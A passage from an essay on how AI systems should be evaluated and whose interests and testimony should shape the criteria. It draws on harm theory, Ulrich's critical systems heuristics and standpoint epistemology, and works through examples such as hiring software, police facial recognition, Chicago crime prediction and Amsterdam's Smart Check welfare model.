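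*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) turns this comparison into a measure for AI decisions. It scores how well off a person is as either 0 or 1 and defines the harm of a decision as the expected loss relative to a baseline decision. Harm can't fall below zero, so gains don't cancel losses.

In the hiring example, the tool's top 40 included 33 of the recruiters' 40 picks. A place on the shortlist counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Compared with the recruiters, the tool harms the 7 people it dropped and benefits the 7 who took their places. The average applicant is no worse off, since 40 out of 400 succeed either way, but the expected harm is 7 in 400, or 1.75%. If the baseline is a random draw of 40 applicants, on average only 4 of them would also be in the tool's top 40. The other 36 would lose their places because of the tool, so the expected harm rises to 9%. Both figures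 are correct, so somebody has to choose the baseline, and a developer would presumably prefer the recruiters because that gives the lower figure.

Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss harm. Suppose a lender's software confuses a man with a bankrupt namesake and refuses him a loan, but a prejudiced clerk would have refused him anyway. He's no worse off than he would have been without the software, but he was still refused a loan because of its mistake.

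*Quantifying Harm* (2022) finds that the comparative definition faces counterexamples that "seem fatal", and instead tests whether a decision caused an outcome worse than some default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) stays close to a "contrastive" account. On that account, the software's refusal harmed the man if the refusal, as opposed to an approval, caused him to go without a loan that would have made him better off. It did, whatever the clerk would have done. An evaluator deciding whether to replace the clerk still needs to compare the software with the clerk. But the contrastive account is better for deciding whom to hear, because the man stays on the list even if somebody else would have treated him equally badly.

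A default also helps separate harm from a failure to help. If a hospital uses software to choose 50 patients for extra visits from a nurse, the patient ranked 51st would have been better off with a higher rank. But if ordinary care is the default, she has lost nothing. Somebody has to choose that default too, and she might dispute the choice.

Harming people is also different from wronging them. Wronging people means violating their rights or otherwise giving them a justified complaint about their treatment. A person who gets a job may harm the runner-up without wronging anyone. A court that secretly feeds a defendant's private letters into its software wrongs him even if the letters lower his risk score. Feinberg observes that bad luck can defeat an interest, but that only people can "invade" one, for instance through negligence. The software that confused the two namesakes therefore didn't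 wrong anybody, though the lender may have wronged someone by relying on it.

### Six hard cases

A translation agency loses most of its customers to an AI service that is cheaper and better. The loss is deep enough to meet Fung's test, but the customers were free to leave, so nobody has wronged the agency. A rule that the service must not reduce agencies' sales would protect the agency at its customers' expense. Miller similarly argues that employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake but have no claim to help award the contract. Lost business therefore gives the agency no claim to supply criteria. It would have a claim if the service falsely told people that the agency had closed, because that would wrong the agency.

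A fraudster whom software correctly catches can still supply some of the criteria for evaluating it. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) mentions software that India's Goods and Services Tax Network uses to find tax evasion. Suppose it flags a trader who has evaded tax. His interest in keeping the money is what Miller calls a "sinister" interest, one opposed to those of most other people, and it gives him no claim. But he also has an interest in seeing the evidence, answering it and receiving a proportionate penalty, as does every honest trader flagged by mistake. He can supply criteria about these matters because the tax authority can coerce him. There is also a practical reason to hear him. Until somebody checks, only the software's output identifies him as a fraudster, so an evaluator who excluded everyone flagged would be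 using that output to decide who may criticise the software.

Suppose a chatbot tells anyone who asks about a government minister that she has a conviction for drunk driving. Her reputation suffers, but she has no claim to a criterion that would keep the conviction out of the answer. Fung suggests ranking conflicting interests by how fundamental they are. In his example, a gay couple's interest in a lasting partnership comes before a third party's interest in not being offended. Similarly, voters' interest in knowing about the conviction comes before the minister's interest in hiding it. She is still entitled to ask for accuracy, including a prompt correction if a court overturns the conviction, because the output describes her. A private citizen in her place would have the same claim.

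People may never learn that a system has scored them. Suppose a landlord's software gives a prospective tenant a low score, and the letting agent tells her only that the flat has gone. She has still been harmed, because she lost the flat. It's harder to say whether the score harms her if the landlord never opens the file. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts the philosopher R. M. Hare with classical utilitarians, who see no harm in an unfulfilled desire if the person will never know about it. That view is awkward for an evaluator, because it implies that a landlord could reduce some harms by hiding them from the people affected.

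The tenant has a claim to supply criteria for the evaluation if she lost the flat because of the score. She also has a claim if the score had no effect but she had a right to know about it, because she was then wronged, though not harmed. She can't press either claim unless somebody tells her about the score, so somebody else may have to speak for her.

Very small losses can add up when many people bear them. If an AI service writes marketing emails so plausible that a million people each waste 30 seconds a day on them, each person's loss is small but regular, and together they lose over 8,000 hours a day. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting people's votes by how much a decision affects them. If scammers used the same service to rob 50 people, and each victim lost 10,000 points while each email recipient lost 1, the recipients together would have twice the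 victims' voting weight. That is a serious problem for a vote, but less so for a list of criteria, which can include both wasted time and fraud. The million recipients have a claim based on their combined loss, and a few of them, or a consumer group, could make it on behalf of all.

Some third parties benefit from a system and would lose out if its deployer withdrew it, such as the seven applicants who reached the shortlist only because of the ranking tool. They have as good a claim to supply evaluation criteria as the seven it dropped, because the all-affected principle covers gains as well as losses. An evaluator who listened only to complaints might recommend withdrawing a system that does more good than harm.

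Fung and Gray describe a case outside AI in which the Gates Foundation gave some $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked, which some people attribute to well-paid AIDS work drawing staff away from primary care. The AIDS patients and the mothers both had a claim to be heard, and neither group could have been relied on to state the other's needs. Fung and Gray also summarise an argument by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich that beneficiaries should have influence even when nobody is harmed, because it's disrespectful to decide for other adults what is good for them.

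### Ulrich's twelve questions

The tenant would be easy to overlook because she doesn't know she has anything to complain about. Critical systems heuristics, which the social scientist Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s, is a set of questions that can help evaluators notice such people. The "system" is whatever people are trying to improve, such as a company's way of hiring, and needn't involve software. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* sorts the questions into four groups, which the table puts in plainer words.

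| Source of | Who? | What? | What makes it difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? | What is its purpose? | How can anyone tell whether it has improved things? |
| Power | Who can change that measure of improvement? | Which conditions of success do they control? | Which conditions are outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
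| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | How can those people free themselves from the assumptions of those involved? | Whose idea of improvement prevails, and how are different ideas reconciled? |

*Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) connects the first nine questions with people involved in a system and the last three with people who are affected but not involved. Evaluators ask each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. For example, the supermarket chain is the intended beneficiary of the ranking tool, but one might think that applicants ought to benefit too. A gap between the two answers shows where people disagree about whom or what to include.

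For Ulrich, the decision-maker is whoever can change the measure of improvement. This definition is a good way to check whether an evaluation gives affected people a real role. Filling in the company's questionnaire doesn't make applicants decision-makers, but being able to choose what the company measures would.

Ulrich calls the person who speaks for those affected but not involved the "witness". Some of those affected, such as future generations, can't speak for themselves. Goodin thinks a guardian for people who can't vote needs to know their interests and be willing to act on them, even against the guardian's own. The same test suits a witness. A charity for homeless people might be willing to speak for the tenant but know little about scoring software, while the company that sells the software understands it but may be unwilling to speak for her. The tenant could speak for herself if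 somebody told her about the score, which would be better than relying on a witness.

The questions can't solve the boundary problem, because Ulrich insists that no method can find the "right" boundaries. He leaves the choice to democratic decision-making once people can see what each proposal omits. The questions can also be hard to use. A master's student who tried them in interviews told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich replied that most people need only the short versions once they understand the point of each question.

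### The legitimacy questions applied to police cameras

Police in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu use a facial recognition system called FaceTagr. Jauhar and colleagues list it alongside police systems in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and New Delhi. They warn that facial recognition mistakes have led to arrests, prosecutions and imprisonment, and note that people affected by AI systems have little or no say in how developers build them. Suppose a shopkeeper in Tamil Nadu walks past a camera, and officers stop him because the software mistook him for a wanted man.

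He may have no witness until he has a lawyer, who will speak only for him and only about this match. People the police have stopped by mistake could be witnesses in an evaluation of the whole system and describe what a false match does to someone's day or business. But they might not speak for passers-by whose faces the software scanned with no further consequence. Those passers-by are in the same position as the tenant whose file nobody opened, and an evaluator would need to find a witness for them too.

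Ulrich's question about emancipation is whether the shopkeeper can reject the police's assumptions or only argue within them. If his only remedy is to show that the match was wrong, he has to accept that a correct match justifies stopping someone. Indian land law gives affected people more power. Jauhar and colleagues report that when the state acquires land for a private company to use for a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent, so they can reject the acquisition itself as well as argue about compensation. A consent rule for facial recognition would face the boundary problem, because officials can't list the people who will walk past a camera next year as they can list the families who will lose their land.

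An evaluator still has to decide whose idea of improvement to use. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 innocent people a day and wrongly match one in 10,000, putting ten people a day at risk of a mistaken stop. An upgrade reduces the error rate to one in 100,000, leaving one person a day at risk. The police would call that a tenfold improvement, and the shopkeeper might agree. Someone who objects to the police scanning everyone would see no improvement, because the cameras still scan 100,000 people a day. Ulrich's question doesn't settle which of them is right, but an evaluator who judges the cameras only by their error rate has already adopted the police's view of improvement.

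## Does being harmed give knowledge that evaluators lack?

A shopkeeper whom the police stop by mistake has a claim to be heard about police cameras even if he can't tell an evaluator anything new. Defenders of participation often go further and argue that the people a system harms understand parts of it better than the people who test it. The fullest case for this comes from standpoint theory, an account of knowledge and power that feminist philosophers and social scientists have been developing since the 1970s.

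### From factory workers to housecleaners

Marxists held that workers were better placed than owners to see how capitalism operates. Feminist writers extended this "standpoint of the proletariat" to women and then to other groups with little power, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* recounts. In a 1983 essay, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued that women did most of the work of raising children and keeping households going, and that this work shaped what they could learn about society. According to Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Hartsock also used a psychoanalytic theory of how infants take on gender roles, and this part of her argument drew the sharpest criticism. The philosopher Sandra Harding pointed out in 1986 that the outlook it attributed to women closely resembled one that other writers attributed to African men and women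 alike. Hartsock's argument about labour didn't depend on the psychoanalysis, so it survived.

In 1986, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described the "outsider within." Black women who cleaned and cooked for white families learned those families' secrets but never became part of them. Collins thought Black women in sociology were in a similar position and could notice assumptions their colleagues took for granted.

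Wylie illustrates the idea with a detective novel by Barbara Neely, whose heroine, Blanche, is a Black domestic worker in North Carolina. Her rich white employers are covering up a murder, and they talk freely in front of her because they assume she is stupid. She also cleans up after them and empties their rubbish. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who knows the town's Black residents and, through them, much about the white families they work for. Blanche is good at reading her employers' characters because her living depends on it, and she has no reason to want their story to be true. Neely could make her heroine right because the story is fiction, but it suggests what to look for in a real case: access to evidence, other people to check it with, practice in interpreting it, and no stake in the official version.

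In a 1992 essay, Harding urged researchers to examine their own position as critically as they examine their subject, and to start from the lives of people outside their circle. She called this "strong objectivity". Scientists usually try to be objective by keeping their values out of their work. When they fail, colleagues with different values catch the mistake, but not if those colleagues share the same assumption. In the hiring example, everyone at the company and the supermarket chain assumes that the recruiters' past choices were right.

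### Having a position and reaching a standpoint

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, attribute three theses to standpoint theorists in general:

- Situated knowledge: what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. This covers the concepts and skills they have needed to get by, as well as what they have seen.
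- Achievement: a standpoint is a set of such concepts and skills that people gain by reflecting together on an oppressive arrangement and resisting it.
- Epistemic advantage: a standpoint that concerns a marginalised group can give those who reach it better knowledge of some subjects.

The achievement thesis distinguishes a standpoint from a perspective, which people have just from their position. Suppose the supermarket chain has bought the ranking tool, and the tool leaves out the woman who spent two years caring for her father. Her perspective includes knowing that the chain turned her down, what she lost as a result and how little anyone explained. She then joins a carers' group and finds that the chain has rejected twelve of its members. The group starts working towards a standpoint by asking why an employer would treat an unbroken work record as a merit, who tends to have one, and what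 they could demand from the chain. Another carer who gets the same rejection and concludes that she must be unemployable shares their position but has no standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher think that someone who has never been out of work could come to share the group's standpoint, but only by taking part in its inquiry.

But social position alone is sometimes enough to give people knowledge that others lack. Wylie describes how archaeologists, most of them women, began to study gender in past societies. They belonged to the first cohorts in their field that were more than 20% female. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism, yet this research challenged sexist assumptions across the discipline. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to ignore a rejected applicant just because she has never taken part in activism.

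The theses about position and achievement both leave open who knows more about what. Wylie rejects the idea that disadvantaged people automatically know more or know better, and doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held it. In a later address, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie describes the effect of social position on knowledge as contingent and specific to a problem or domain.

### The argument applied to AI evaluation

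None of this was about software. To get from the three theses to a conclusion about AI evaluation takes five premises:

1. What people can easily learn about a system depends partly on their position in relation to it.
2. The people who design evaluations are seldom in the position of those whom the system harms.
3. Some of the people whom it harms have worked out together how the harm comes about.
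4. They therefore know things that bear on the evaluation and that the evaluators don't know.
5. The evaluators can't easily get this knowledge without them.

It follows that an evaluation that leaves these people out will be less well informed than it could be.

Few people would deny that a person's position affects what they learn. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that even philosophers who reject standpoint theory can accept a weaker version, which claims only that people in different positions have different evidence. Evaluators usually haven't been harmed by the kind of system they evaluate, although a developer may once have been harmed by a ranking tool.

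The premise that affected people work things out together is much less secure. Domestic workers in one town know each other, as do people on one factory floor, but job applicants ranked by the same software may never meet and may have nothing else in common. The premise is more plausible when a system affects people who already have an organisation, such as carers, tenants or former prisoners. Otherwise, an evaluator will find only perspectives at first, and may have to help bring people together before they can develop a standpoint.

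The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that outsiders can learn what oppressed people know, except for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like to the person who has it. Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, because they have more relevant experience and more reason to think about it. But Dror thinks other people are often to blame for not having learned the same things.

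Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, which takes up Dror's argument, suggests that social position can still serve as a proxy for sources of knowledge that we can't observe directly. An evaluator can't see in advance which applicants have thought hard about hiring software, but can see which ones it rejected. A tendency for affected people to know more is also enough for most practical purposes, since an evaluator with a month will usually learn more by asking carers than by trying to work out alone what they know. Still, Dror's argument weakens the claim that only the people harmed can supply this knowledge. A caseworker who has spent ten years helping carers find jobs might have much of it too.

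### Which disagreements to keep

AI researchers have mostly used standpoint theory to criticise how developers combine people's judgments. Suppose five people label an online post for a test of hate-speech software. Four see nothing wrong with it, but the fifth recognises a coded insult that she and others have spent years documenting. A majority vote records the post as harmless, and the test then penalises software that flags it. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this "perspectival homogenization", meaning that some step in a system's development suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason.

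Fazelpour and Fleisher advise asking people for reasons along with their labels, and letting them respond to each other. If the fifth labeller explains where the insult comes from, the others can check her explanation. If she has misread the post, her label can count for less, since the aim isn't to preserve every minority opinion. Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the same advice to questions that seem purely factual. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk that her colleagues miss, because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the system's output. An averaging procedure would treat her as an outlier.

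However, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) argue in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* that when robust evidence already supports one answer, a panel that gives every view an equal share of the seats will over-represent unfounded views.

A common objection to standpoint theory is that it treats groups as uniform, as if all women or all former prisoners saw things the same way. Fazelpour and Fleisher make the same criticism of AI researchers who misapply the theory. Recruiting more labellers of the fifth labeller's ethnicity won't help if none of them has had the chance to learn what she knows, and it may give the developer false confidence that the right people were included.

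The categories can also be unreliable. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals. They examined the best-known dispute in the field, over reoffending scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that the journalists who had compared the scores of Black and white defendants didn't know how the county had determined each defendant's race. An evaluator who picks participants from such records has the same problem.

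Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead, which risks deferring to a group's most prominent members. They base their case on philosophical argument and research into how diverse groups perform. They report no experiment comparing evaluations by people with and without a relevant standpoint.

### Interviews about a crime-prediction tool

The closest thing to a field test is an interview study about an algorithm that predicts where in Chicago crime will occur. Academic researchers had trained the algorithm on public records of violent and property crime, and no police department was using it. The researchers had also used it to study policing, and found that when crime rose in wealthy areas, arrests rose too, but in poor areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They called this "enforcement bias" and suggested sending patrols where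 the need was greatest.

For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) approached 62 people and interviewed 18 of them about that finding. The interviews lasted 39 minutes on average. Seven interviewees worked for community organisations, six were researchers, including one of the developers, and five came from the public sector, including two police officers. Ziosi and Pruss asked them what they understood by the bias, what problems it caused and what anyone should do about it.

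The answers fell into six groups. Some interviewees used the bias to argue for reforming how police allocate patrols, some to reaffirm existing policing, and some to reject predictive tools altogether. Others wanted to reveal police conduct by collecting data on it, reframe crime as a product of segregation and poverty, or repair families and communities. One officer denied any bias, saying patrols went where the data showed crime. A community organiser wanted to ask how the information could help build healthy communities, rather than how to reduce crime. One of the developers, asked why the team had chosen to predict crime, began with "No particular reason" and then explained that they wanted an impactful problem and crime had plenty of data.

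The interviewees started from the same statistic but wanted to judge the tool by different criteria, which tended to match their own relationship to the police. This is good evidence that evaluators' choice of criteria depends on who they are, but much weaker evidence about who is right. Only two of the 18 had been through the criminal legal system themselves, although another seven worked directly with people who had. One person with that experience declined to suggest further interviewees because academics so often exploit the community.

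Views also differed within each group, which exposes a danger in the achievement thesis. A senior academic said that people in high-crime neighbourhoods ask for more police. An officer claimed the support of a "silent majority" there. A member of a community organisation agreed that many older Black residents want more police, but said this was because they didn't know of any alternative. All three were speaking for residents whom the study doesn't quote. If residents who want fewer police have reached a standpoint, and those who want more haven't reached it yet, then the theory will always support the view of whoever applies it. An evaluator could test the claim that older residents don't know the alternatives by describing the alternatives to them and asking again.

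Ziosi and Pruss use standpoint theory to argue for centring people with experience of incarceration, and say that doing so would rule out crime-prediction tools. They openly state that they do not support such tools. But one could accept everything their interviewees said about policing in Chicago and still think a tool for exposing police conduct was worth having, as some interviewees did.

### Ranking views when nobody is neutral

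Standpoint theorists say that everyone sees society from a particular position within it, and that some people see parts of it better than others. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, call the second claim the theory's most controversial. Critics such as Susan Hekman have asked how both can be true. If every view is partial, there seems to be no neutral position from which to judge one less distorted than another.

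Wylie replies by distinguishing two senses of objectivity: a person's detachment from her subject, and a set of virtues that a claim has if it fits the evidence closely, holds up in new settings, agrees with other things we know and explains what it is meant to explain. No claim can have all of these virtues to the highest degree, and how much each one matters depends on the question. But people can use them to compare claims without first finding a neutral person. A feminist archaeologist who is far from detached may still produce a better account of who made the tools.

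This works well for factual disputes. The officers in Chicago thought that police presence makes residents feel safe, while some community organisations saw it only as enforcement. Researchers can survey residents and study what happens to crime when patrols change. Whether anyone should predict crime at all is a different sort of question. Evidence is relevant, but two people could agree on all of it and still disagree about how much surveillance is acceptable, and we can't use Wylie's virtues to rank their answers. The same is true of the carers' demand that a human reread challenged applications. Their experience gives them good reasons for it, but it is still a demand rather than a factual claim, and other people may reasonably weigh it against the cost.

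The rival ideal of an impartial judge is appealing for that weighing. Moral philosophers have long imagined a judge who has no stake in the outcome and gives equal weight to every interest. Adam Smith's impartial spectator is a famous version, and Miller's selection committee, which owes candidates due consideration but no seat, is a modest one. Such a judge can weigh everyone's interests evenly, which no affected party can do. The carers will naturally notice the harm to people with gaps in their work records before the harm to people with poor spelling, and the seven applicants whom the tool promoted will see little harm. Somebody has to compare these interests, and it should not be one of the fourteen people whose jobs depend on the answer.

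But an impartial judge can weigh only the interests she knows about. In the diary case, even perfect fairness between the siblings would not reveal the sister's worry about the chatbot's record of her diary. The ideal also tends to assume that any rational person would reach the same verdict in the judge's place. Wylie's introduction, *When Difference Makes A Difference*, questions that assumption, because people bring different experience and expertise to a problem.

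Courts combine the two ideals by having a judge who needn't have seen the events hear witnesses who needn't be impartial. Standpoint theory is mainly about who would make a good witness. It conflicts with the ideal of impartiality only when judges take their own neutrality for granted. In that case, Harding's advice to examine one's own assumptions seems right even if one rejects the rest of the theory.

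### What disadvantage hides

People at the bottom of an arrangement can also find it harder to understand. Wylie quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who points out that oppression often includes being denied an education, and with it the history and theory that would explain the oppression. Workers in maquiladora factories know in detail how managers get the most work out of them, but they may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia, or whether it will move again to Indonesia.

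Other people's ideas can also keep harmed people from understanding their experience or being believed about it. *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* examines how the powerful can have an unfair advantage in shaping everyone's understanding of society. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, apply two related concepts to algorithms. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. For example, a rejected job applicant who has never heard of "algorithmic discrimination" may blame herself or the recruiter.

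The problem is worse when the system is hidden. The tenant scored by a landlord's software knows only that she didn't get the flat. She might sincerely tell an evaluator, in detail, how the letting agent was prejudiced, and be wrong. Blanche could watch her employers, but the tenant can't watch the software, and critical reflection can't make up for that.

Pooling records can partly make up for this. One research group in the Chicago study had used freedom-of-information requests to publish its own dataset on police misconduct. It also worked with victims of police violence to build simple software that sorted residents' complaints. This showed that certain tactics recurred in different places and years, a pattern no single complainant could have seen.

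Even people who know they are dealing with AI tend to see only part of what can go wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, most of which presented the participant as the user. Half the scenarios described only a task, such as asking for a nut-free recipe, and participants had to suggest what might go wrong. The other half also described a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts.

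In the task-only versions, 26.7% of answers mentioned made-up information and 27.8% mentioned some other kind of poor output. Participants rarely mentioned earlier causes, such as how developers had collected their data or whether they had explained the system's limits. They were better at naming consequences, and tended to name the same ones whether or not the scenario had told them what went wrong. They thought of bodily injury in the recipe scenario, but of wasted time and the spread of false beliefs in a trivia-quiz scenario that illustrated the same type of failure.

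The survey is only indirect evidence about third parties, because 93% of the participants used generative AI themselves. Non-users, who made up 6.5%, were more likely to bring up problems with data collection, and one of them called the technology theft. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that putting people in the user's position may have made them less likely to think of malicious use. The survey does suggest that people notice failures they can observe but have trouble tracing them to a source. A rejected applicant can observe less than a user, who at least sees the output.

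### Different questions, different witnesses

Testimony is best at conveying what a harm is like. Dror allows this exception, and it matters to an evaluator who has to decide whether a mistaken police stop is an inconvenience or something worse. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, recalls talking to a man whose prison had systematically deprived him of enough food during a long sentence. Chamberlain thought it appropriate to defer to him about the morality of that treatment as well as the facts. Some of what such a witness knows may be emotional. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppression can bring an affective advantage as well as an intellectual one. If it can, a complaints form with fields only for dates and sums of money will leave out part of the evidence.

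Testimony is also good evidence of how severe a harm is, within limits. The shopkeeper can say that he lost a day's takings and several regular customers because of the stop, and that he would rather have had a burglary, but he can't say whether it was worse than what a robbery victim would suffer if the police had no cameras. To make that comparison, someone has to hear from both people and weigh what they say.

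People can often explain how a harm reaches them even when records don't show it. A human rights researcher in the Chicago study described police in Louisiana who targeted Latino people but recorded them as white on the tickets. An evaluator who compared the ticketing of Latino and white drivers would find nothing wrong, because the false entries hid the discrimination. The drivers know they are Latino, so comparing a few of their tickets with their accounts would reveal the false records.

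Rates are much harder to learn from testimony. Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 40 of 400 applicants. It picks 2 of the 40 applicants with a long gap in their work record, or 5%, and 38 of the other 360, or 10.6%. The carers' group knows of twelve people with gaps, all of whom were rejected. But any twelve people without gaps would also have about a one-in-four chance of all being rejected, because the tool rejected almost 90% of them. Carers who got an interview also had less reason to come to the group's meeting. Only the full records show that people with gaps were shortlisted at about half the rate of the others, and with just 40 of them even that could be luck, so the evaluator would want more batches. Still, the company had tested for differences between men and women and might never have looked at gaps if the carers hadn't raised them.

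The carers also can't tell why the tool ranks them low. It might penalise the gap itself, the age of their last reference, or the way they write their dates. The company can find out by changing one of these in an application and running the tool again. Experts can also find it hard to identify technical causes from only a description of what happened. When Li and colleagues showed each of their scenarios to four specialists in responsible AI, at least two disagreed with the researchers' diagnosis in 3 of the 24 cases.

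An evaluator therefore shouldn't trust a witness equally on every question. Quaresmini and colleagues measure testimonial injustice as the gap between how reliable a speaker is and how much credibility listeners give them. Suppose the shopkeeper's reliability is 0.9 on what the stop did to him and 0.3 on why the software matched his face. An evaluator who gives him 0.6 credibility on both is right on average, but underrates him by 0.3 on the first question and overrates him by 0.3 on the second.

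## Turning an account of harm into a criterion

A shopkeeper whom the police stopped by mistake can tell an evaluator what one version of the software did to him on one day. His account doesn't show whether next year's version would be acceptable. To judge that, the evaluator needs a criterion, something to measure and a value at which the system fails. Getting there from an account of harm takes six steps:

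1. Collect accounts from people the system affects.
2. Name the interest that the system set back.
3. State the criterion.
4. Choose an indicator.
5. Set a threshold.
6. Check with the people who testified that the test still means what they meant.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes a similar sequence from measurement theory in the social sciences. Researchers pick a broad concept such as unfairness, define it and split it into measurable parts, work out how to score those parts, and apply the scoring to data. Many neglect the definition. The paper mentions tests for toxic language that ignored dialect and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other speech. An advantage of starting with somebody's experience instead of a concept is that researchers can go back to that person at the end.

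### From a complaint to a test

A Dutch dissertation by Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan's first-person account of the welfare system. Ceylan compares benefits to a trap that people leave more damaged than they entered it, and then insists that "citizens must be given complete insight into their data", including files, notifications and notes, whenever they ask. This demand is closer to a criterion than most complaints are, but an evaluator could still lose its meaning at every step of turning it into one.

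The trouble can start with how she collects the account. If she had shown Ceylan a description of a scoring tool and asked for comments, Ceylan would probably have commented on the tool and might never have complained that case managers tend to be control freaks.

Next she has to name the interest, which is in seeing what the municipality does and being able to answer it. An evaluator in a hurry might classify this complaint as a privacy issue because it concerns personal data, and recommend that fewer officials see the file or that the city remove names from it. Ceylan wants nothing to be anonymous or to happen without citizens' knowledge, so treating her complaint as a privacy issue would lead to almost the opposite remedy.

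A fitting criterion is that anyone who applies for welfare can ask to see, and be shown, everything the municipality holds on them, including notes and risk scores. "Transparency" would be too vague, since a municipality could claim it by publishing the software's code. An evaluator who left out case managers' notes because they are awkward to disclose would make the criterion too narrow.

The indicator might be the share of requests that the municipality answers in full within four weeks. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call it "proxy displacement" when an easily measured quantity replaces the thing people care about. In one of their cases, a health system used cost as a stand-in for patients' needs and under-enrolled Black patients. The same problem could arise here if the municipality decides what counts as a full answer, because it could leave out the notes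 and still score 100%. An independent evaluator could draw 50 files at random and compare each with what the applicant received. Mondal and Bhardwaj also recommend a table that links each group's goals to the indicators chosen for them, so that somebody has to defend each substitution.

If the municipality sets the threshold for on-time replies after seeing the results, it can choose 80% because it reached 82%. Even a threshold of 95% set in advance can hide a problem in the remaining 5%. If all the late replies went to people who needed an interpreter, Ceylan might say that the municipality had failed, so the evaluator may also need a threshold for each group.

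When the evaluator goes back to Ceylan, reading out the wording and asking whether it's right won't help much, because most people will nod. It is better to describe results. One municipality answers 96% of requests on time, but each reply is 300 pages of codes. Another answers only 90% on time, but a clerk goes through the file with each applicant. The first passes and the second fails. If Ceylan thinks that's the wrong way round, the criterion has to require that applicants can understand the reply. (Ceylan may also have had a change of mind since the interview. The evaluator should accept that, but keep the old version on record.)

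### Criteria that nothing can outweigh

An evaluator can either trade a criterion off against others or treat it as a veto, which makes any system that fails it unacceptable however well it does otherwise. Suppose version A of some welfare software finds 24 of every 30 wrongful claims but can't explain its flags, while version B finds 20 and can. If the evaluator treats explanations as worth three extra claims found, A scores higher, by 24 to 23. If explanation is a veto, the evaluator rejects A even if it finds all 30.

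The difference between harming and wronging people is a fair guide to which criteria should be vetoes. An extra week's wait harms an applicant, and faster payments later might make up for it. If the city secretly feeds her private letters into a risk score, it wrongs her, and paying other applicants sooner doesn't change that. But the people who supply a criterion should say whether they mean it as a veto or as a weight to be balanced against other criteria, because an evaluator who treats a veto as a weight changes the criterion, even if she keeps the exact wording.

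Vetoes can favour whatever is already in place if evaluators apply them only to new systems, and several vetoes that are each reasonable can together rule out every possible system.

Criteria also differ in whether they take the system's existence for granted. A developer can comply with "The model must not use age" by changing the model, but no version of the model complies with "The city should not score welfare applicants." An evaluator who assesses only the current version of a tool can't apply the second criterion. The evaluator can apply it by assessing how the city checks applications instead. They can then compare the tool with alternatives such as caseworkers, random checks and fewer checks, and doing without the software becomes one of the conclusions they can reach.

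### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud-detection model for welfare shows how an objection to a system can turn into a request for changes. According to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), the city began designing the model, called Slimme Check, or Smart Check, in 2019. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses, to estimate whether an application deserved investigation. Investigators could then ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

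In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that could advise the city but not overrule it, and which no longer exists. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, lists its three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth were discriminatory.
- Processing personal data in this way to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate.
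- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, according to Guo and colleagues.

The city removed potentially discriminatory variables, took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, and went ahead with a pilot in 2023. Goelzer concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did change the model, but the council had said that the city should stop, and the city responded mainly to the advice it could meet by editing a list of variables.

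The demand for transparency also changed meaning. The city described the model as making it transparent which data led to a flag in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling, confirms that the application form told people about the algorithm and let them opt out. But she found it unclear whether the city told flagged applicants why the system had picked them. A model that is transparent to the staff who use it can still fail Ceylan's criterion.

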